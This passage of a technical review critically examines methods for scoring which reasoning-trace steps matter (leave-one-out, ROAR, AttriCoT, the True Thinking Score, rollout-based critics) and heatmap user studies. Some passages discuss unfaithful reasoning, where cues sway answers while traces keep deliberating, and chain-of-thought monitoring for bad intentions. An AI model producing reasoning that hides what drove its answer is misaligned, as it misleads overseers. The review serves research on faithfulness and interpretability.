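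Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model mattered more than task difficulty. This may be because, when selecting traces, they left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning is most performative on those problems.

DeepSeek-R1 expresses doubt less often when it seems to know the answer from the start. Boppana and colleagues looked at its MMLU-Redux traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such steps reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference is some evidence for this, but the abstract's claim that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts of confidence is too strong, since the confident traces had them at nearly half the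 rate of the others. Within traces, these steps didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The relation varied with the model, the dataset and how many steps apart the two could be and still count as coinciding.

Stopping early is a practical test of whether the remaining steps matter. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux once their probe reached 95% confidence, which kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Scalena and colleagues' probe had to predict a final answer for several steps in a row before it stopped the model. On competition mathematics, requiring five such steps kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens, while requiring only one kept 89% and saved 39%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from the probe stopping the model too soon. In most of these traces, the model did not need the later steps to reach its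 answer, but a low score for a single step could not have shown this.

### Necessity without redundancy

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, propose a score for whole traces that is supposed to take redundancy into account. Necessity is the fraction of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the fraction of steps that produce the original answer on their own. The score is

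$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one step alone is sufficient to produce it, the score is $0.33 \times 0.83 = 0.28$. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if few of its steps are necessary and the chain of thought doesn't improve accuracy much.

A trace with two steps shows which cases the score can distinguish. Suppose the model needs only one of the steps, needs both, or uses neither because it can answer from the question alone.

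| | Needs either step | Needs both steps | Ignores both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each step | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each step | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Effect of deleting both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Necessity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Necessity × (1 − sufficiency) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score is zero whether the model relies on redundant steps or ignores them. Multiplying by one minus sufficiency doesn't change this, because necessity is already zero in both cases. Shapley values separate these two cases but give the same result whether either step is enough or the model needs both. Combining leave-one-out with the effect of deleting both steps distinguishes all three cases and takes very little computation. The True Thinking Score, which averages a step's effect in an intact and in a perturbed context, would also detect the redundant steps here.

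Redundancy could explain the low necessity that Basu and Chakraborty report, though they argue this is implausible. They reason that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. For GPT-5.4 on sentiment classification, necessity was 0.1%, which they say would imply at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality gives $k \le 1/\text{necessity}$, so 1,000 is the maximum number of routes, and there could be just two. If two separate routes are each sufficient, removing any one step leaves the other route intact and necessity is zero. One of their examples appears to have this redundancy. Asked about a film review that said "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several steps that each described slowness or dissatisfaction, and any one of them would be enough to support the answer.

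The sufficiency test is also flawed because its prompt contains the original question as well as the single step. GPT-5.4's sufficiency of 98.2% on sentiment may only show that it can classify a film review from its text alone.

The highest scores are also suspicious. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.869 on sentiment, with a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. There are only two possible answers, positive and negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. A sufficiency of 1.6% probably means that most replies contained no answer that the extraction program could read. If the program counted these replies as changed answers, they would raise necessity and lower sufficiency, and the model would appear to reason faithfully. Basu and Chakraborty report that correcting the program for one set of news articles lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to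 3.5%.

The same doubt applies to the finding that some models need a chain of thought but none of its particular steps. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of mathematics problems right with a chain of thought and 2% without, and only 1.4% of its steps were necessary. On sentiment it got 3% right without a chain of thought, again far below chance. Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter instructions about the output format, which didn't help, and took this as evidence that the model couldn't answer without reasoning. But a model that couldn't reason would guess, and on sentiment its guesses would be right far more than 3% of the time. Counting unreadable replies separately would show whether they explain the low scores.

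### Reading a score near zero

A near-zero score shows that changing the step, in the way the method changed it, made little measurable difference to the answers. Deleting every statement of the same result together can help explain why. If the answer then changes, the step was redundant rather than decorative. For a rollout score, one can also make the model answer at the start of the trace. If it gives the same answer as the rollouts, it may not have needed the reasoning. If it can't answer but nearly all the rollouts succeed, the model needs the reasoning and reliably produces it.

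Small effects can also add up. Fifty steps that each raise the probability of an answer by 0.01 raise it by 0.50 in total, but each step is far below the 0.1 threshold that Du and colleagues use. Gradual increases seem to be common. When their thinking model ended with a wrong answer, the probability of that answer had climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Macar and colleagues found that a misleading hint also usually influenced the reasoning gradually. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the hint's effect was on sentences the model didn't write, which scores for written sentences can't measure.

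A sentence that has no effect may still be worth reading. When a model that screened job applicants wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time. But Macar and colleagues found that the sentence itself had very little effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Someone monitoring an AI agent for bad intentions would want to see such a sentence, whatever its importance score.

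## Removing low-scored parts to check the scores

If the scores are accurate, deleting all the steps scored near zero at once should leave the answer unchanged, and deleting the highest-scored steps should soon change it. Leave-one-out uses deletion to produce scores, but researchers can also use deletion to test scores they already have. They have compared saliency maps this way for years, and some now do the same with step scores.

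### Deletion curves

To draw a deletion curve, also called a perturbation curve, one sorts the parts of an input by score, removes the top $k$, and measures how far the model's output falls:

$$D(k) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without its } k \text{ highest-scored parts}).$$

With a good ranking, the curve should rise early, so we can grade the method by the area under the curve without knowing the correct scores.

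But the output can also fall because the model has never seen such inputs, which is a general problem with edited inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. So about 63 of the 76 points the original network lost came from the inputs being unfamiliar, and only 13 from missing information.

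A method can therefore produce an impressively steep curve because removing almost any pixels hurts the network's performance. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all produced steep curves in this experiment. Comparing these curves with one from random removal helps only partly, since some patterns of missing pixels may confuse a network more than others.

### Remove and retrain

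Hooker and colleagues tried to keep the unfamiliarity of altered images from affecting the comparison with their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They first computed a saliency map for every training and test image. They then replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better ranking, because the new network could not find the lost information elsewhere in the image.

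They tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks for each condition. As controls, they used a random ranking and one from an edge filter, neither of which uses the model. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after they removed the top-ranked 90% of pixels.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
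| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, though in their figures guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of random at 10% on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad also failed to beat random removal in most conditions. The exceptions were two variants of SmoothGrad, which both did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy images before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

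Part of the poor result comes from the sign of the scores. On Birdsnap, a network trained on the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest reached 62.6% accuracy. A network trained on the 10% ranked lowest reached 60.3%, and one trained on a random 10% reached about 38%. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels were therefore both more informative than random ones, probably because pixels with strongly negative scores also matter. Squaring the scores moves both groups to the top of the ranking, and all three basic methods then did slightly better than random.

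### The shape of what is removed

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. This matters because a network can often guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't reconstruct a whole missing bird. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect with two random controls on another set of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 62.0% accuracy after they removed a random 90% of pixels, but only 5.3% after they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Neither control contains any information about a model, yet the rectangle would have looked like an excellent explanation.

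They also blurred existing maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar improvement from smoothing its own method's maps. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may therefore have succeeded partly because of the shape of their maps, and beating scattered random pixels is weaker evidence than it seems.

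### Information in the data and use by the model

A deeper objection is that ROAR never tests the original network after the removal. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark. A new network trained on images without the watermark learns to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores badly on ROAR.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is different from the original. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been uninformative or redundant. If they were redundant, accuracy should eventually fall suddenly as more are removed. They accept that ROAR can fail for simple models that ignore some features altogether, for which a random ranking may beat the best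 possible one. They think deep networks avoid this problem because every feature can contribute to the output. But a network that could use a horse's shape may still have learned to rely on the watermark.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows the gap between the two questions. Each example had 16 features. Only the first four contained a signal about the label, but all 16 shared a common source of noise. The ranking they called the worst possible put the 12 features without a signal first. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly damaged a linear model, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the first feature with a signal was removed, which they count as a success for ROAR. Yet the best linear model uses the other 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the original model did depend on them. Both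 results are correct, because ROAR tests whether a new model can do without these features, and deletion without retraining tests whether the original model was using them.

Retraining therefore removes one confounder but changes the question from what a model used to what the data contain.

### AttriCoT

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use deletion both to score steps and to evaluate the scores. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, the trace and the final answer into units, mostly sentences or paragraphs. It deletes one unit at a time, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records the log probability of every later unit as originally written. The model generates no new text, so a sequence of 100 units takes about 100 passes.

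For each unit $t$, it then fits a linear model to the results,

$$S_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, z_\tau ,$$

where $S_t$ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit $t$, and $z_\tau$ is 1 if the earlier unit $\tau$ is present and 0 if it is not. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of unit $\tau$ for unit $t$. Scores therefore exist for every pair of units, and not only for a step's effect on the final answer.

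With the default settings, the linear model adds nothing. If every altered text lacks exactly one unit and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, as in the reported experiments, the equation fits the data perfectly and

$$\beta_{\tau,t} = S_t(\text{full text}) - S_t(\text{text without unit } \tau).$$

This is leave-one-out, measured in log probability.

To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the units before unit $t$, starting with the highest-scored, and plotted the fall in $S_t$. They averaged the curves over all output units. The experiments covered four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets: GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU-Pro (many subjects), GPQA (difficult science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The strongest competitor was the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*. The table shows the percentage by which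 the area under AttriCoT's curve exceeded the area under that method's curve. For GSM8K, the table uses the better of two versions of that method.

| Dataset | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18 | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 10 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| GPQA | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| ZebraLogic | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 cases, although the two methods were nearly equal on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was also 41 to 131% larger than the area for the best ranking from a language model asked to order the units by importance.

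Wei and colleagues conclude that AttriCoT is more faithful to the model's behaviour than the alternatives, but their test favours it. In their version of the comparison, AttriCoT and the competing method delete the same units one at a time. The competing method measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes, while AttriCoT measures the fall in the log probability of the written text, which is also what the curve measures. AttriCoT gives its top rank to the unit whose deletion lowers that log probability most, so no other method can do better when only one unit is deleted ($k=1$).

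The later points on the curve do add a test of whether the effects of single deletions predict the effect of deleting several units together. Those predictions could fail for redundant steps. If a result appears twice, each copy may score near zero, even though deleting both early would make the curve steeper. Wei and colleagues tried a version that also deletes random pairs of units, which increased the area by at most about 1%. But it samples only about 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 units, so it would probably miss most redundant pairs.

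Scoring and evaluation also use the same kind of unfamiliar input. If a sentence becomes improbable only because the text before it no longer makes sense, the drop will look like importance in both the score and the curve. The published comparisons include no random ranking, and ranking units by how recent they are might be an even more useful control. Wei and colleagues found that importance falls steeply over the first few steps of distance, so simply removing the nearest units might produce a respectable curve. More independent evidence could come from resampling the highest-ranked units and checking whether the later text changes as the scores predict.

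### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, address redundancy directly by scoring each step in two contexts. They make the model answer immediately after a step $s$ and record its confidence in $y^\ast$, the answer it gives after the full trace. They then repeat this with an altered step $s'$, in which they have changed each number by up to 3. Steps without numbers are simply left out. Let $C$ be the preceding text and $C'$ the same text with its numbers altered. The necessity and sufficiency effects are

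$$N(s) = P(y^\ast \mid C, s) - P(y^\ast \mid C, s'),$$
$$U(s) = P(y^\ast \mid C', s) - P(y^\ast \mid C', s'),$$

and the True Thinking Score is

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N(s)| + |U(s)|\big).$$

The check in the first section's invented trace shows why the second effect matters. After the computation, the model already has the answer 400, so altering the check might lower its confidence only from 0.91 to 0.87. If the numbers in the plan and the computation are wrong, an intact check might give 400 a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for an altered one. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.04+0.50) = 0.27$, whereas necessity alone would be 0.04. Most of the score comes from what the check could do if the earlier numbers were wrong. In the original trace they were right, so even a high score doesn't prove that the model relied on the check.

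Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it seems useful but has little effect on the answer. In practice, they count steps that score below 0.005. On the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps fell below this threshold, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Calculations were the most common type of low-scoring step. High scores were rare, with only 6.4% of steps above 0.3 in a 7-billion-parameter model's traces for AIME competition problems.

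These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning doesn't contribute to the answer, because a forced answer reveals little about early steps. In the invented trace, the plan had the largest effect on the rollouts but hardly changed the forced answer, so its True Thinking Score would be only around 0.02. On a harder problem, where an early forced answer is almost never right, a decisive plan could easily score below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps tend to score higher.

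They also tested the scores without removing any steps. They took the average difference between the model's activations on high-scoring steps and on steps that scored zero, and added it to the activations of altered steps that the model had been ignoring. For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, this turned right answers into wrong ones in 55.5% of cases, as if the model now followed the altered numbers, compared with 1.5% for a random vector of the same size. Subtracting the difference, to make a model ignore an altered step, gave less clear results. With a small Nemotron model on AIME, it corrected 91.2% of wrong answers, but a random vector corrected 76.5%. These figures are for the best layer in each case. They are some evidence that the score tracks something inside the model, at least for steps with numbers.

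### Pruning and retraining

Zhao and colleagues next removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces for MATH and had the model answer from the remaining steps. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. When they removed the lowest-scoring steps first, the model kept most of its accuracy with up to half of the steps gone.

The gap between the two curves shows that the ranking contains information about which steps the answer needs, but such a gap may be fairly easy to achieve. A step that states the final result will probably score highly. Removing that step deletes the result from the trace, and if the step is kept, the model may only have to copy the result.

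The gap also doesn't show that the score is good at finding removable steps, because Zhao and colleagues report no curve for random removal. That curve could well stay flat even after many steps are removed, since Nikankin and colleagues' search in random order discarded most of the steps, although it checked the answer after each removal. Zhao and colleagues instead compare removal by score with other ways of shortening a trace, such as telling the model to be concise.

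They then fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own MATH traces, with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. The table compares the result with two other training methods. TokenSkip removes words that a separate model rates as unimportant, and the other method trains on short traces that Nemotron wrote when given concise examples.

| Training | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
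|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 732 | 76 | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84 | 686 | 76 | 308 |
| Own concise traces | 79 | 496 | 79 | 324 |
| Traces pruned by True Thinking Score | 88 | 488 | 87 | 279 |

According to the abstract, self-training reduces reasoning length by 66%. But in these figures, the MATH traces shrank by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens, which is 67% of their original length. The GSM8K traces shrank by 20%.

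This experiment resembles ROAR, since it also removes parts by score and then retrains, but it is a weaker test of the score. ROAR removes the highest-ranked parts to see whether performance collapses, while Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked parts and hoped performance would hold. Hooker and colleagues also tried removing the lowest-ranked parts, which they called "keep and retrain", and found that it hardly separated good methods from bad ones. On ImageNet, networks trained on the top-ranked half of the pixels mostly reached 71 to 73% accuracy, whichever method did the ranking, and networks trained on a random half reached 69%.

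ROAR also removes pixels from the test images, whereas Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model is tested on ordinary problems and writes a new trace for each, which can include any kind of step that was pruned from the training traces. The experiment therefore shows that the model can learn to write shorter traces, but it gives little evidence about whether the pruned traces contained enough information to solve the problems they were written for.

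Zhao and colleagues don't report a result for random removal either. In Liu and colleagues' ThoughtFold experiment, random removals were nearly as good as attention for accuracy, though not for length. Zhao and colleagues also don't report what happens after fine-tuning on the complete traces. That comparison is particularly important for the 11-point gain on GSM8K, because fine-tuning on correct solutions might improve accuracy whatever the length of the traces.

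A closer equivalent of ROAR would fine-tune separate copies of the model on traces missing their highest-scoring half, their lowest-scoring half or a random half, then test each copy on traces with the same kind of gaps. Song and colleagues' rectangle is a reason to use two random controls, one that removes scattered steps and one that removes a continuous passage, each removing as many tokens as the score-based removal does. A model can probably restore a missing line from the lines around it more easily than it can restore a whole missing argument.

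### What successful pruning supports

If a model still gives the right answer after half of its trace is removed, the remaining text is enough for that answer. If a model trained on these shortened traces stays accurate, it can learn to reason more briefly. Both findings help a developer who wants to save computation, and neither depends on why the removed steps were there.

Neither finding shows that the model ignored those steps in the original run. A redundant step may have been the copy the model used, and a step may also have influenced what the model wrote next. In the invented trace, most rollouts that started before the plan missed the right answer. Deleting the plan from the finished trace would still probably change nothing, partly because the plan had already shaped the remaining steps.

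Zhao and colleagues make much the same point about earlier work on shortening traces, noting that a step may have contributed to the answer even if it can be pruned. This also applies to their own pruning results. Testing whether a removed step influenced the original run requires rollouts that leave it out.

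## Judging importance by reading the text

Most people who look at a heatmap or a reasoning trace read it and form an opinion of what the model did. Few go on to delete parts of it, retrain a model or sample rollouts. Researchers have tested how well this kind of reading works, first with heatmaps and more recently with traces.

### What people did with heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's prediction and a heatmap for each, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The heatmaps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. One model was sound, and the others had planted defects.

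Across the three kinds of heatmap, participants gave the sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and a model trained on wrong labels 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights and one that had never been trained on the breeds in the photographs. But they mostly said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because the heatmaps looked wrong.

Heatmaps should have helped most with a model that relied on the background, since such a model can name the right breed for the wrong reason. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. In a separate test on a classifier of birds and dogs, the same methods did highlight the planted backgrounds, so participants could probably have seen the evidence in their heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues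 caution that participants could check the dog breeds themselves, and might rely more on heatmaps in a field they don't know.

In that study, anyone who looked at the background could have spotted the problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group, so that a classifier could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They also used striped patterns and blurred backgrounds, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photos of dogs.

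When a hand X-ray had the tag, the defective classifier's heatmaps highlighted it, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map. However, the heatmaps of a normal classifier, which ignored the tag, also resembled that ideal map, with an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.61. When an X-ray had no tag to highlight, the SSIM between the two classifiers' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. By their own rule of thumb, values below 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two classifiers. But an engineer usually has only one classifier and can't make this comparison.

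They then ran a rating study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. They tested SmoothGrad; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance; and a method that finds the most influential training examples. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
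|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the defective model. SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so people were less confident in the model but still didn't reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion. It uses a different way of evaluating explanations and argues that some explanations may be able to reveal an unknown signal.

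A wider review, Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), is also more favourable to heatmaps. It covers 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of these 47, 55% found some benefit, 70% found some case with no effect and 30% found some harm (one study could report all three). The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for biases in a model. Müller counts both of the rating studies above as evidence of this, though the 2020 study is weak evidence because every participant saw heatmaps. When people had to classify images themselves, the maps rarely helped. A map that highlights a sensible region tends to convince people that the prediction is right, and in several studies people with maps agreed more often with wrong predictions.

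Highlighted words have had similar problems. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people tried to edit hotel reviews to lower a fake-review detector's confidence in its verdict. When the detector was BERT, popular methods of scoring the words in each review did not help them, but a list of word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did. Those weights describe the detector's general behaviour rather than its response to one review.

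### Reading a trace for its dependencies

Readers are even more likely to mistake a reasoning trace for an account of what the model did than they are a saliency heatmap. A heatmap needs interpretation, while a trace consists of sentences, many of which seem to give the reason for the next one.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees on reasoning traces for primary-school word problems. In each of the 50 questions, a target sentence and four earlier ones were marked, and participants had to pick which of the four, if deleted, would make the model write something different in place of the target. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct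 only 40% of the time.

In one example, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts to plan instead. The more obvious choice, an earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes the 60 meters, is wrong.

The example also suggests a weakness in the test. Levy and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token. If restating the distance and starting a plan were about equally probable, deleting almost any sentence could change which one the model wrote. They counted only large changes in meaning, which excludes rewording but not this kind of near-tie. They also measured the effect on one later sentence, not on the answer. The result is good evidence that readers can't predict what a deletion will do to the text, but weaker evidence about whether they can find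 the steps that decide the answer.

### Finding the steps that changed the outcome

Du and colleagues test the second ability with language models as readers, measuring importance by the advantage estimated from rollouts. They begin with two self-checks from a trace on a geometry problem. The first raises the possibility of "an error in the problem setup", and the second, 85 steps later, reads "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first check made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. The second check is more specific, which might suggest to a careful reader that it matters, but it matters because there was an error to find.

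The main data are 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with thinking mode off. Each model answered 180 problems from six mathematics datasets, ten times per problem. An additional set of traces comes from the smallest model with thinking mode on.

With 50 rollouts at each point, comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only differences of about 0.28. Detecting a difference of 0.1, the smallest that Du and colleagues wanted to count, would take about 392 rollouts per point. They avoid this expense with changepoint detection, which pools the rollouts from neighbouring steps. The method divides the trace into segments and assumes that the chance of the final answer stays constant within each. If $K$ of the $N$ rollouts in a segment reach the answer, the estimated chance is $\hat p = K/N$, and the segment's cost is

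$$C = -\big[K\log \hat p + (N-K)\log(1-\hat p)\big].$$

An algorithm then finds the division with the lowest total cost, including a fixed penalty for every boundary. Without the penalty, it would put a boundary at every random fluctuation. Du and colleagues simulated traces in which nothing changes and chose the smallest penalty that put a boundary in no more than 2% of them. For most of their data, that penalty was 6.

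Suppose the chance of the answer rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and stays there. If each level lasts for ten steps, there are 500 rollouts on each side, and a boundary lowers the cost by about 5 on average. That is slightly less than the penalty, so the method will often miss the change. In Du and colleagues' simulations, it found such changes 54% of the time. With 25 steps on each side, the boundary lowers the cost by nearly 13, and the method found the change 96% of the time.

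They discarded boundaries that failed the 0.1 threshold or that they couldn't pin down to a single step. Of 17,310 boundaries, 7,563 remained, and the typical jump was about 0.31. To check the method, they split the rollouts at each point in half, selected steps with one half and measured them again with the other. Between 97 and 99% of the selected steps passed again, compared with only 10 to 36% when they tested each step separately. On simulated traces without any change, separate tests wrongly flagged at least one step in 14 to 25% of traces, while the full method did so in less than 0.04%.

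This strictness makes the method miss some real effects. It finds an isolated jump of 0.15 only about half the time, so the share of steps with an effect above 0.1 is probably somewhat higher than the reported 1.8%. It can also mislead when the chance rises evenly over several steps. In simulated traces with a rise spread over ten steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 67% of the time. Du and colleagues found signs of such gradual rises in up to 13% of the thinking model's traces.

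### How well judges and critics did

Each judge was a Qwen model with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Its input was the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step to rate. The critics were the same models, fine-tuned on rollout results.

Accuracy would be a useless measure because a judge that called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues instead rank the steps by predicted importance and use the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. If 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential and a judge's top 20 include 9 of them, precision is 45% and recall is 50%. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

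Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the rollout labels contain errors. To estimate the highest achievable score, Du and colleagues split the rollouts again, ranked the steps by the advantages estimated from one half, and compared this ranking with labels from the other half. This gave a split-half noise ceiling of around 0.6. The best untrained judge reached 0.065, and 0.080 on AMC 23, a dataset held out from the critics' training. The table shows the critics' results on held-out parts of the datasets used in training. The last two rows give precision among the 0.5% of steps that a critic ranked highest.

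| Measure | Random ranking | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, incorrect responses | about 0.02 | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Area, correct responses | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Top 0.5%, incorrect responses | about 0.02 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Top 0.5%, correct responses | about 0.02 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |

Critics reached about half of the noise ceiling on incorrect responses, but only 10 to 20% of it on correct ones. Without the ceiling, an area of 0.3 would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a mediocre critic with good labels or an excellent critic with bad ones. The same uncertainty affects Levy and colleagues' 29% and the correlations of around 0.2 between attention and resampling in *Thought Anchors*. A study that already has rollouts can compute a noise ceiling without running the model again, so doing so is well worth it.

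The name is slightly misleading, since a good predictor could exceed this ceiling. Its ranking uses advantages estimated from only 25 rollouts at each point, with a standard error of up to 0.14, and a perfect predictor would not have that noise. So the critics' shortfall may be larger than the table shows.

As Du and colleagues mention, some of the critics' success on incorrect responses may come from simply recognising the step that states the final answer, which is easy to spot and often consequential in those responses. Comparing the critics with a baseline that flags only those steps would show how much more they had learned.

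The wording of the judge's task also mattered. When Du and colleagues took the differences between judges' estimates of the chance of the answer after successive steps, the results were no better than random at any model size. Asking directly for the step's effect worked up to three times as well, and larger judges did better, so a judge much larger than those tested might get closer to the ceiling. But critics hardly improved with size, which suggests that the text may not contain much more of the information they need.

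It might not, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which isn't on the page. The plan in the first section's invented trace has an advantage of 0.50 because only 40% of rollouts reached the right answer without it. If a stronger model that always accounts for the overlap had written the same trace, the plan's advantage would be about zero. A reader who doesn't know which model wrote the trace can't distinguish these cases. A critic trained on one model's rollouts can learn something about what that model tends to write, which may be part of why training helped so much.

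In one published example from the experiment with 100 anecdotes, the prompt contained a cue and the final verdict was nearly certain from the start. The trace still weighs intentions and consequences for several paragraphs, much like the trace without the cue. The model switched to the cue's verdict on 58 anecdotes, did not adopt it on 5, and had already given the same verdict without the cue on the other 37. Even among those 37, consequential steps were much rarer with the cue. The cue had apparently made the reasoning unnecessary without changing the answer, so comparing answers with and without the cue would not reveal its influence.

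These results have limits. The judge and critic tests mainly use traces from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, although the results for the 8-billion-parameter model were similar. Apart from the anecdotes, all the problems are mathematical. With thinking mode on, consequential steps were rarer, the ceiling was only about 0.3, and critics did even worse relative to that ceiling. The study also measures importance only by advantage, so a judge may get no credit for correctly identifying logically necessary steps.

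### Whether a step is correct and whether it mattered

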